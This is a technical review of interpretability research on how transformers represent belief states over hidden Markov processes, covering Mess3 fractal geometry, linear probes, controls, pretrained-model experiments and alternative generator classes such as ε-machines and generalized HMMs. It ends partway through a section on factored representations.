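# Finding hidden sequential structure in neural network activations without labels

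## Hidden states, beliefs and activations

Many sequences come from a process whose state is hidden. For example, a weather station might record rain or sun but not the pressure system that determines which occurs. A neural network that predicts such a sequence well probably carries some estimate of the hidden state, since the estimate improves its predictions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, try to find out whether a given network holds such an estimate, where it is held and how it changes from one step to the next. Often the researcher built the process and knows its hidden state at every step, which makes the search much easier. It is harder to find the hidden states, and the rules by which they change, from the network's activations (its internal numbers) when nobody has labelled the states.

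### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in laboratory experiments, arbitrary symbols) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is the only training signal, so the network never receives the hidden states of whatever produced the text.

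For each position, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer. The activations that matter most here are in the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream has perhaps hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything on its own, and most methods look for directions and subspaces instead.

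### Generators and beliefs

The generator in most of the controlled experiments is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It moves at random among a finite set of hidden states and emits one visible symbol per step. One matrix per symbol defines the HMM. The entry in row i and column j of the labelled transition matrix T^(z) is the probability that the process, now in state i, emits symbol z and moves to state j. Adding these matrices together gives the ordinary transition matrix T, whose rows each sum to 1. Some other classes of generator need fewer dimensions for the same data.

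Papers differ on whether the process emits a symbol before or after it moves to its next state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a benchmark for methods that look for states, the process emits a symbol from its current state and then moves. In other papers, it moves first and emits from the state it reaches. Labelled matrices cover both cases, but anyone comparing beliefs across papers has to check which order each paper uses.

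Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example, the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. Suppose an observer knows the rules but joins midway, without knowing the current position. If the first two symbols they see are 01, the coin flip must come next, because the cycle can't produce that pair at any other point. If they see 10, the process is equally likely to be at the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01, but has a three in four chance of being 1 if the observer saw 10.

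This is why next-token prediction requires tracking more than next-token probabilities. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next token equally well but do worse on the one after. For recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward through time, Shai and colleagues (2024) cite a theorem that this state must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future if the network is to predict the next token as well as possible. The theorem does not directly apply to transformers, which can look back at earlier positions, so they treat the corresponding claim about the residual stream as a hypothesis. The argument also does not determine how the information is represented. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves one such prediction task perfectly without representing the relevant quantities linearly.

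The quantity that the observer keeps is the belief state: the probability distribution over the generator's hidden states, given the symbols so far. Write it as a row vector b. When symbol z arrives, the new belief is

```
b′ = b T^(z) / (b T^(z) 1)
```

For each state, the numerator gives the probability that the process emitted z and is now in that state. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up these probabilities to give the probability of z. The starting belief is normally the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the process spends in each state.

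Two histories that lead to the same belief imply the same probabilities for every possible future, and similar beliefs imply similar probabilities (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026, *Transformers learn factored representations*). Some papers define a belief state by this predictive property alone. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does, so even an exact copy of the history qualifies. Here the term has a narrower meaning, a distribution over hidden states.

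The phrase "the generator's hidden states" is ambiguous because infinitely many HMMs produce any given process. For instance, splitting a state into two copies that behave identically doesn't change the distribution of outputs. Shai and colleagues (2024) therefore expect a network to reflect the states of a minimal generator, the smallest one that produces the data. Without labels, a method can at best recover a minimal description of the process, not whichever redundant version the experimenter happened to write down.

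### The Mess3 process

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, introduced a three-state HMM under the name Mess3, and it has since become a standard test case. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, define it with two parameters, α and x, and the shorthand β = (1−α)/2 and y = 1−2x:

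```
         | αy  βx  βx |           | βy  αx  βx |           | βy  βx  αx |
T^(0) =  | αx  βy  βx |   T^(1) = | βx  αy  βx |   T^(2) = | βx  βy  αx |
         | αx  βx  βy |           | βx  αx  βy |           | βx  βx  αy |
```

At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability y or moves to one of the other two states, each with probability x. It then emits a symbol that depends on the state it is now in. The most likely symbol is 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. This symbol has probability α, and each of the other two has probability β. The symbols give more information about the state when α is high, and the process tends to stay in each state longer when x is low.

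(Descriptions elsewhere do not always match. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, an explainer, describe the symbol as right 90 per cent of the time and wrong in each of two ways 5 per cent of the time. In the matrices above, with x = 0.05, those are the chances of staying and of jumping.)

With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, y is 0.9 and β is 0.075. The observer starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each state. Jumps between states are symmetric, so a possible jump leaves this belief unchanged. The observer then sees a 0, which state 1 emits with probability 0.85 and the other two states emit with probability 0.075 each, so the new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

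When a 1 arrives next, the observer first has to allow for the jump. State 1 keeps nine tenths of its 0.85 probability and gains a twentieth of the 0.15 held by the other two states, for a total of 0.7725. States 2 and 3 have 0.11375 each. Multiplying by the probability that each state emits a 1 gives roughly (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). These add up to 0.163, the probability of seeing a 1 at this point, and dividing by that sum gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier 0 keeps the probability of state 1 fairly high. If the symbols had come in the other order, the first two numbers would be swapped, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts.

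With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the states change more often and the symbols are less reliable. The same two symbols give beliefs of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and then about (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), which are flatter at both steps.

In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities are a scaled and shifted copy of the beliefs, so if one can be read linearly from a network, so can the other. The matrices give the probability that the next symbol is z as β + (α−β)(x + (1−3x)b_z), where b_z is the belief in the state that favours z. For the first setting, this is about 0.114 + 0.659 b_z. Shai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this one-to-one correspondence for the generators in their own experiments. Evidence that a network keeps beliefs in addition to its next-token predictions has to come from processes like Zero-One-Random, where different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities.

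### A triangle full of points

A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a fixed number of states. For three states, it is a triangle, and each point in it represents three probabilities that add up to 1. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and a point's distance from a side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. The belief geometry of a process is the arrangement in the simplex of all the beliefs that an optimal observer can reach.

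For Mess3 the arrangement is a fractal because each symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller one by a fixed function. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, a 0 sends corner 1 to (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), corner 2 to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and corner 3 to (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). The update keeps straight lines straight, so every point of the original triangle lands inside the triangle with these new corners. Symbols 1 and 2 likewise shrink the triangle towards their own corners. The belief must therefore lie in one of three small triangles after one symbol, one of nine smaller ones after two, and one of 59,049 after ten, with one triangle for each possible history. In the limit, the possible beliefs form a set made up of three smaller copies of itself.

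Wentworth and Lorell compare this with the "chaos game", a method for drawing the Sierpinski triangle that starts from any point, applies one of three shrinking functions at random, marks where the point lands and repeats. The observer's belief moves in the same way, with each random incoming symbol determining which function is applied. The Sierpinski triangle contains exact smaller copies of itself, but the copies in Mess3 are warped because the update divides by a number that depends on the current belief. Marzen and Crutchfield estimated the box-counting dimension of the set of beliefs, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled area, at about 1.8 for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

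Three states are enough to generate Mess3, but exact prediction needs infinitely many distinct beliefs. For HMMs of this sort, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) showed in *Divergent Predictive States* that a dimension of the belief set equals the rate at which the necessary memory grows as one resolves the beliefs more finely. An unsupervised method therefore cannot, in general, find the number of hidden states by counting clusters of activations. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state, but in the first worked setting no history raises the belief in any state above about 0.99.

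The fractal also shows the beliefs without the dynamics among them, as Paul Riechers, one of the researchers behind this line of work, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Someone who found such a fractal in a network would still have to work out which belief each symbol leads to from each starting belief.

### Probes and measures

Shai and colleagues (2024) used a linear probe to find the figure in a transformer. A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that a researcher fits to activations to predict a quantity already known for each of them. For beliefs, it has the form b ≈ Wa + c, where b is the belief, a is the activation, and the matrix W and vector c are chosen to make the squared error small.

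The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the target that the regression explains. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), which uses text resembling ordinary language instead of toy symbols, the probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was the true one 57.7 per cent of the time. The optimal observer was right 76.2 per cent of the time, because even perfect reasoning cannot always identify the hidden state.

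A high score does not show that training put the information in the network. Abdullah X reports an R² of 0.925 for reading beliefs from small trained transformers under the easiest conditions, but the score was nearly as high for a network of the same design with random weights. Running the same analysis on such a network is called the untrained control.

Researchers mostly compare two probability distributions, p and q, using the KL divergence, the sum over all outcomes of p·log(p/q). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives too little probability to outcomes that are common under p. In the first Mess3 example, the correct forecast after a single 0 is (0.674, 0.163, 0.163). If p is this forecast and q ignores the 0 and gives each symbol a probability of one third, the KL divergence is about 0.24 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

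A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. According to Simplex (2025), a research organisation that studies belief geometry, the rationale is that a network packs many rarely active features into fewer dimensions than there are features, and the SAE separates them again. Simplex doubts that this accurately describes what networks compute, because beliefs form multidimensional shapes whose directions are far from perpendicular.

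### With labels and without

In supervised reading, the researcher knows the generator, computes the correct belief for every history and checks whether the activations contain it. In unsupervised discovery, the researcher has the activations, and usually the symbols that produced them, but not the states or the transition rules. Wentworth and Lorell proposed unsupervised discovery for networks trained on real-world data, by searching the activations for self-similar sets and inferring from their symmetries what the network tracks. They acknowledged that much work remained, because even in the toy transformer the fractal is noisy enough that it would be hard to spot without knowing what to look for.

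Many methods fall between the two. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, uses no labels. Piotrowski and colleagues applied it to transformers that had learned Mess3 and got recognisable fractals, but they had the correct figure for comparison and in some cases rotated the result slightly to match it. Abdullah X groups activations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that also uses no labels. But the number of clusters, four, comes from the known generator, and a matching step uses the true states to decide which state each cluster represents. Abdullah X states that the benchmark does not cover recovering named states without labels. Knowledge of the answer can also influence the choice of layer or the decision to look for an HMM, and a method described as unsupervised may still rely on that knowledge at any of these points.

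## Reading known states with a supervised probe

In the supervised procedure, a researcher trains a network on sequences from a known generator, runs it on many contexts and records an activation for each one. They label each activation with the correct belief for its context, fit a linear probe on some of the contexts and measure its error on the rest. The results show what structure an unsupervised method could find.

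### The Mess3 experiment

In 2024, Shai and colleagues applied this procedure to a small transformer trained on Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. The network had four layers, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context window of ten symbols. Mess3 has three symbols, so there are 88,572 possible contexts of one to ten symbols, few enough to run them all. The researchers recorded the residual stream for each context after the last layer, just before the network turns it into a prediction. They then used ordinary least squares to map its 64 numbers to the three belief probabilities.

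The three probabilities add up to 1, so the map picks out a flat, two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space. The activations plotted in that slice closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, compared with a squared distance of 0.40 between the belief after a single 0 and the center of the triangle.

A regression with 64 inputs might be able to fit almost any cloud of points to the desired figure, so Shai and colleagues repeated the fit with shuffled labels. The targets still formed the same fractal, but each context was paired with another context's belief. The regression then mapped every activation to the center of the triangle, which is the best guess when the inputs carry no information about the target. They also fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent, and the error was about the same. This second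 check is weaker than it looks because two contexts that differ only in their earliest symbol have nearly the same belief, so most of the held-out contexts were very similar to one in the fitted set.

They also repeated the fit at several points in training. The fine structure was missing early on and emerged gradually, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions approached the optimum. Training therefore produced the fine structure, although a network with random weights can score well on a coarser measure such as R².

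Wentworth and Lorell argued that the fractal is less surprising than it looks, because the belief update itself produces it. If a linear map can recover the three probabilities from the activations, a plot of those probabilities must show the fractal.

Shai and colleagues explained that they chose Mess3 because its fractal is a detailed prediction that the experiment could have contradicted. The network might have learned a cruder predictor or stored the beliefs in a nonlinear form, as the hand-built transformer does. This is a fair defence of the experiment, since the theory doesn't guarantee a linear representation. But the evidence is the small regression error, and the fractal is a striking way to display it. They acknowledged that they tested only whether the beliefs were present, not whether the network uses the update rule to move from one belief to the next.

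### Beliefs spread across layers

In Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can separate them. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on the Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR) process. The process repeatedly emits two fair coin flips, followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It has five hidden states: one before the first flip, two after it (one for each result), and two after the second flip (one for each value the third symbol must take). An observer who joins midway can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities.

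In this network, the probe failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but worked on the vectors from all the layers joined into one long vector. The distances between pairs of beliefs read from the network matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between the correct next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represented some histories differently even though they imply the same next-symbol forecast.

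Shai and colleagues argue that the regression fails at the final layer because that layer only has to produce the next-symbol forecast, so the network can discard any distinction there that doesn't affect the forecast. This doesn't explain why no earlier layer held the whole belief. Overfitting is also a much greater danger than it was with Mess3, because the joined vector gives the regression at least 256 inputs, while RRXOR can produce at most 512 different sequences of ten symbols. The shuffled and held-out fits that Shai and colleagues describe are for Mess3.

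### What attention computes first

Even when one layer contains the full belief, an earlier point in the network may contain something that resembles it. The exact update is recursive, because the effect of a new symbol depends on the belief so far. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead computes a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions all at once. In the first layer, each vector depends only on the symbol at its position and on the position itself.

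Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what estimate of the hidden state such a sum can give:

```
r = π + Σ_s [ P(state now | z_s) − π ]
```

Here π is the stationary distribution and z_s is the symbol at position s. The term P(state now | z_s) is the belief of an observer who has seen only that symbol. Each symbol adds a correction to π that does not depend on the other symbols. In Mess3, a correction is multiplied by 1−3x with each step, because the jumps between states make old symbols less informative.

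With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, this factor is 0.55. A new 0 adds (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) to the uniform distribution, and one step later its contribution shrinks to (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). After a 0 and then a 1, the sum is about (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), fairly close to the exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Repeated symbols make the error larger. After ten consecutive 0s, the sum gives state 1 a value of about 0.92, while the exact belief levels off at about 0.82. The sum adds the full correction for each new 0 even though the earlier ones have already made state 1 likely.

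Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with a range of settings and found this computation in them. The attention weights hardly depended on which symbols were present, and they fell with distance roughly as powers of 1−3x. The vectors that attention added to the stream pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. Just after attention, the activations formed the fractal that the sum predicts. The MLP, a small network that makes up the second half of the layer and processes each position separately, then warped this fractal into the exact belief geometry. The formula matched best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The researchers do not have a full mathematical account of the warping.

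Their theory also predicted that a network with one attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1−3x is then negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign with distance, which one head can't do because attention weights can't be negative. In practice, a network with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network recovered the correct geometry.

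In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a one-layer transformer trained on another three-state HMM. The transformer's output weights nearly matched those of an optimal linear predictor that adds up separate contributions from the last eight symbols.

The choice of layer therefore matters. The sum and the exact belief are closely related, so a probe for exact beliefs could score well between attention and the MLP, even though the activations there represent the sum. An unsupervised method applied there could find a clean fractal and infer the wrong update rule. Using the final layer avoids this problem for Mess3 but would miss most of the structure in RRXOR.

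The beliefs also do not account for everything in the final layer. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components of the final residual stream explain 77 per cent of the variance, and the first three explain 98 per cent. The belief triangle has only two dimensions, so a substantial part of the variation must either come from something other than the beliefs or arise because the triangle is curved in activation space.

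### A hidden state planted in text

In these experiments the HMM generates the entire language, which has two or three symbols. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea instead added a single hidden variable to text resembling ordinary English. As the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, with the hidden state determining which one. The eight states formed a ring, and at each token the state had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors.

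The correct belief can still be computed in this setting. Jerpelea could run the writing model under each of the eight directions and calculate the probability it gave the next token. These probabilities replace the fixed emission probabilities of an ordinary HMM. A second transformer, with 110 million parameters, then learned from about 102 million tokens of the finished text without access to the writing model. The R² of 0.49 and the accuracy of 57.7 per cent quoted earlier come from a probe on this second transformer.

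Most of that score does not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained a control network on text with the same eight directions, but with each change of state equally likely to lead to any of the other seven. When the control network read the ring text, a probe on it still reached an R² of 0.41, because a network can infer a good deal about the active direction from recent words without having learned which state tends to follow which. The two networks scored the same before the first change of state in each document, as expected, since knowing the transitions does not help there. Only the remaining 0.08 of the first network's R² is therefore evidence that it learned the transition rule.

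Jerpelea also looked for the ring itself by averaging the activations for each state and plotting the eight averages on their first two principal components. The averages fell in the correct order around a circle, but the circle disappeared when Jerpelea used only the opening stretches. The first plot was misleading because activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbor.

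A weaker ring remained in other directions. A circle fitted to the averages in the true order explained 38 per cent of the variance among them, more than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle. This is good evidence that the transition rule influenced how the network arranges the states. The ring would have been very hard to find without labels, because it was not among the main directions of variation and computing the averages required knowing the state at every token.

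### Language models that nobody trained for the task

Pretrained models offer a harder test, since the researcher does not control what they learned. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long series of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The hidden quantities are the distribution's mean and spread, which the model has to infer from the series. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast for the next one closely matched the distribution.

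As the mean changed, the activations moved along a smooth curve. Linear classifiers distinguished nine means between 300 and 700 with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse and worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented "higher mean" throughout. Sarfati and colleagues also edited the activations, moving them in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards the average activation for 700. By the time the forecast was centered on 500, it had become far too wide. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value.

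This result is compatible with the flat triangles found for Mess3. A belief about the mean is a distribution over hundreds of possible values, and near-certainty about each value puts the belief near a different corner of a very large simplex. A path that passes close to one corner after another can't be straight, even if a linear map can recover every probability.

The evidence also differs in kind because the classifiers' labels were the generator's mean and spread rather than beliefs computed for each context. The probes therefore test the model's estimate of these values more than its uncertainty about them. The hidden quantity stayed fixed in most of the experiments, but in one, Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's forecast soon centered on the new mean, but it widened in the process and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

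Dai and colleagues gave pretrained models sequences from actual HMMs that the models had not been trained on, so a model had to work out both the rules and the current state from the sequence itself. Across 12 models and 75 HMMs, predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequence grew longer. The researchers then probed one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. They reduced its activations to their leading principal components, then fitted a regression from those components to the exact belief, holding out a fifth of the sequences.

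For a three-state HMM, 243 components were enough to read the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. With nine components, R² was high only in the early and late layers. The recovered triangle had a fractal-like structure similar to the one in the small transformers, but it was visibly noisy even where R² was high.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. They took two sequences that imply different states, copied activations from the second into a run on the first, and checked whether the forecast changed to match the second. In Qwen it did, even when they altered only the directions that the probe reads. For an HMM with slowly changing states and unreliable symbols, however, R² was already high in layers 0 to 2, but replacing the entire vector there did not change the forecast as expected. This may be because later layers gather the same information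 again from earlier positions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe also reached a high R², but the intervention failed completely.

Dai and colleagues ran the same tests on other quantities that a predictor might keep. One was the bigram forecast, which depends only on the latest symbol. A probe could easily read it from Qwen, but for the HMM with slowly changing states, altering it had almost no effect on the output. Altering a forecast computed from a short window of recent symbols had a much stronger effect. They conclude that the models approximate the correct answer from a limited window and do not update beliefs exactly. If that is right, the probe for exact beliefs succeeded on a model that computes something else, presumably because a good approximation is close enough to the exact belief for a regression to recover the belief from it.

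### The generator has to come first

In each of these experiments, the labels came from a process the researcher had chosen. Nobody has written down the transition matrices for ordinary text, so there are no labels to fit the activations to. Shai and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow with scale. Exact beliefs soon require too much computation, and for natural language the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent the beliefs only in compressed form.

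A researcher could guess a generator and test it, but the result would be hard to interpret. A poor fit might mean that the guess is wrong, or that the beliefs are in another layer or in a nonlinear form. A good fit would not determine the number of states. For example, suppose one state of Mess3 is split into two identical copies, with a fixed chance of entering each. The new beliefs are a linear function of the original ones, so if a linear probe can recover one set perfectly, a linear probe can also recover the other.

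R² can still rank proposed generators, and a search program can use it as a reward. But the candidates have to come from another source, because regression doesn't help determine what kind of process to propose.

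## Choosing the kind of generative model

A researcher looking for a generator first chooses which class of models to search. A search limited to finite automata will return an automaton even if something else generated the data. A model from a very broad class may predict well but have no states that a person could name. The choice also determines what to look for in the activations, because each class implies a different arrangement of them.

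### Automata, HMMs and causal states

The simplest choice is a deterministic automaton. It has a finite number of states, and the starting state and the symbols read so far determine the current one. If a network tracks only the automaton's state, its activations should form a finite number of tight clusters, at least one per state. The automaton doesn't predict how far apart the clusters are. This class suits tasks where the input determines the state, such as following the moves in a board game. Researchers can extract the automaton by clustering the network's hidden states.

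In an HMM, the observer is usually uncertain about the state, so the predicted shape is the belief geometry inside the simplex. This geometry may contain only a few beliefs. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) lists seven for the Zero-One-Random process: the center of the triangle, three points of partial knowledge (after 0, after 1 and after 10) and the three corners. Once the belief reaches a corner, the observer remains certain of the state, and the belief moves from corner to corner as the process cycles through its states. Clustering could recover this whole structure, but not the fractal of Mess3.

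An HMM is unifilar if the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, which means that each row of each T^(z) has at most one non-zero entry. Zero-One-Random is unifilar, but Mess3 is not, because every entry in its matrices is positive. Any symbol can accompany any transition, so an observer who learned the state would become uncertain of it again after the next symbol.

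Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction from physics, defines states without reference to a generator. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and their transition probabilities make up the ε-machine, which is always unifilar because adding the same symbol to two equivalent pasts leaves them equivalent. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) describes the ε-machine as the unique minimal model among those that predict optimally, and measures its size by the entropy of its states, called the statistical complexity. Zero-One-Random has three equally likely causal states, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The four uncertain beliefs are not causal states, because the definition uses infinitely long pasts and an observer with such a past knows the position.

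This definition is attractive for unsupervised work because it removes any redundant states in the experimenter's own description. However, a small generator can have an enormous ε-machine. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that the set of causal states can be finite, fractal or continuous. For Mess3, every point of the fractal is a separate causal state. The ε-machine is therefore most useful when there are few causal states or when a coarse grouping of them is good enough. It also depends on the direction of time, since a process can have finitely many causal states for predicting forwards and infinitely many for working backwards.

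Causal states also don't define distances. They group equivalent pasts, but the geometry comes from linear relations among the predictions. After 10 in the Zero-One-Random process, the belief is halfway between two corners, and the probability of any future is the average of its probabilities at those corners. For example, the three in four chance of a 1 two steps later is the average of 1 and 1/2. These averages can hold even when the coordinates are not probabilities.

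### States that are not probabilities

A generalized HMM (GHMM) keeps the arithmetic of an HMM but allows negative entries. The probability of a sequence is still a product of matrices between a starting row vector and a final column vector:

```
P(z₁ z₂ … zₙ) = η T^(z₁) T^(z₂) … T^(zₙ) 1
```

The state is now a predictive vector, updated by the same rule as a belief, but its entries needn't be the probabilities of hidden states. The formula only has to give every sequence a nonnegative probability. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, point out that dropping the other constraints simplifies the search. The larger class has a single smallest model, up to a change of coordinates, whereas requiring every candidate to be a proper HMM leads to a hard constrained optimization.

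Quantum HMMs lie between the two classes. Their state is a density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution. For a single qubit, the smallest quantum memory, the density matrix corresponds to a point in a ball called the Bloch ball. Every point on the ball's surface is an extreme point, whereas a triangle has only three, its corners, so a finite list of mutually exclusive states can't describe the ball. Finite quantum models can generate every process that finite HMMs can and some others. Finite GHMMs can generate still more, which researchers call post-quantum. In all three cases, the data are ordinary symbols and the network is an ordinary program, and "quantum" refers only to the smallest known kind of model for the data.

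The Bloch Walk process is an example with four symbols that no finite HMM reproduces exactly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives matrices for which the state is a point in a disc, starting at the center. A 0 moves the point from (0, 0) to about (0, 0.27), and a second 0 moves it to about (0, 0.51). A 1 cancels a preceding 0. A 2 after the first 0 moves the point to about (0.27, −0.26), adding a horizontal component and nearly reversing the vertical one. Each symbol always has a probability between about 0.18 and 0.32, so the network has to learn these rules from a weak signal.

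*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (ICML 2026) tests whether networks learn such shapes. The researchers trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network (LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla RNNs) on three processes: one generated by an HMM, one that a finite quantum model can generate but no finite HMM can, and one that neither can generate. In each case, a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) recovered the predicted states from the activations: beliefs in a simplex for the first process, points in the Bloch ball for the second, and general predictive vectors for the third. The fits were much better than those for classical Markov models with finite memory.

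Riechers, Elliott and Shai give details for an experiment with the same design, using Mess3, the Bloch Walk and a post-quantum process called Moon. Their networks had four layers of 64 units and read eight symbols at a time, and the regression used the concatenated activations of all four layers. They compared the angles between pairs of predicted states with the angles between the same pairs as read from the network. R² was 0.99 to 1.00 for transformers and LSTMs. A Markov model that remembers the last three symbols scored 0.36 to 0.56 on the two non-classical processes. Untrained networks fitted the predicted states poorly.

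These numbers make the comparison look more demanding than it is. The researchers measured the angles after applying the affine map, which can stretch and shear the activations, so the angles are another measure of fit and don't describe the raw activations. The Markov model is also easy to beat, because many of its states are identical or at right angles. An HMM with a few dozen freely fitted states would be harder to beat.

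As with Mess3 alone, a network that kept only its next-symbol forecast could pass, because in all three processes the forecast probabilities determine the state through an affine map. FRDN, a fourth process in the earlier paper, avoids this problem because it has two symbols, so the forecast is a single number, while its state varies in three dimensions. Riechers, Elliott and Shai report good fits for FRDN in all four architectures.

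But one of FRDN's symbols always resets the process to the same state, and contexts of up to eight symbols can produce only 16 different states. The regression had 256 inputs and at most 510 contexts to fit. The main reason to trust the result is therefore that the same procedure produced poor fits for untrained networks.

Networks can reach similar final geometries through different computations. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), networks predicted the steps of a walker heading for a target on a grid. Transformers isolated the walker's relative position and remaining time after the first attention block, then turned them into a prediction. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but had no such separate stage. A search that relies on this stage could therefore work on transformers but fail on recurrent networks.

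An HMM remains the better first choice for a researcher who wants states they can name. A GHMM makes more sense when the aim is the smallest predictive description, or when adding states to an HMM keeps improving the fit.

### Several processes at once

Much of what a network has to track may consist of separate parts. A story has a speaker, a place and a tense, and each can change while the others stay the same. If every combination counted as one hidden state, the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of parts.

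Shai and colleagues (2026) compare two ways for a network to represent its beliefs about a process made of several parts. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of the parts' states. A factored representation has a separate belief about each part, in its own subspace at right angles to the others. For example, if one two-state part has the belief (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.6, 0.4), the joint belief is (0.54, 0.36, 0.06, 0.04). Joint beliefs over these four combinations can vary in three dimensions, while the factored representation needs only two. If the parts are independent given the symbols seen so far, multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint belief, so the network loses no information by factoring.

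A joint distribution over five three-state factors has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities. They must sum to 1, so representing it takes 242 dimensions. Each factor's own distribution has three probabilities with the same constraint, so the factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

A search program has far fewer numbers to find if it models each process separately. Shai and colleagues used three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, and gave each combination of their outputs its own token, for a total of 3³ × 4² = 432. A single unfactored model would need a 243-by-243 matrix for each token, or about 25.5 million entries, while five separate models have 153 entries in total. But to use the smaller description, the program must also discover how each token breaks down into five hidden outputs, which can't be read from the token's label.

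A linear probe can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because the belief about one factor is a sum of entries in the joint belief and can be read from either representation. Shai and colleagues recovered all five geometries with linear probes, and then counted dimensions. At the start of training, about 100 principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in their transformer's activations. By the end, 11 were enough. At the same threshold, the factored hypothesis predicts 10 and the joint hypothesis 135. Results were similar for a network with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which is more than enough for the joint representation.

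To check whether the subspaces were at right angles, they varied the outputs of one factor at a time, holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, had about 12 important dimensions. That is the number needed to encode the five outputs separately (two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol one), so the embeddings already represented much of the hidden code before any attention took place.

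They then tested two cases in which the factors were not fully independent. In the first, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's changes depended on the outputs of the factors before it. The observed token reveals all those outputs, so a factored representation still loses no information, and the network learned such a representation.

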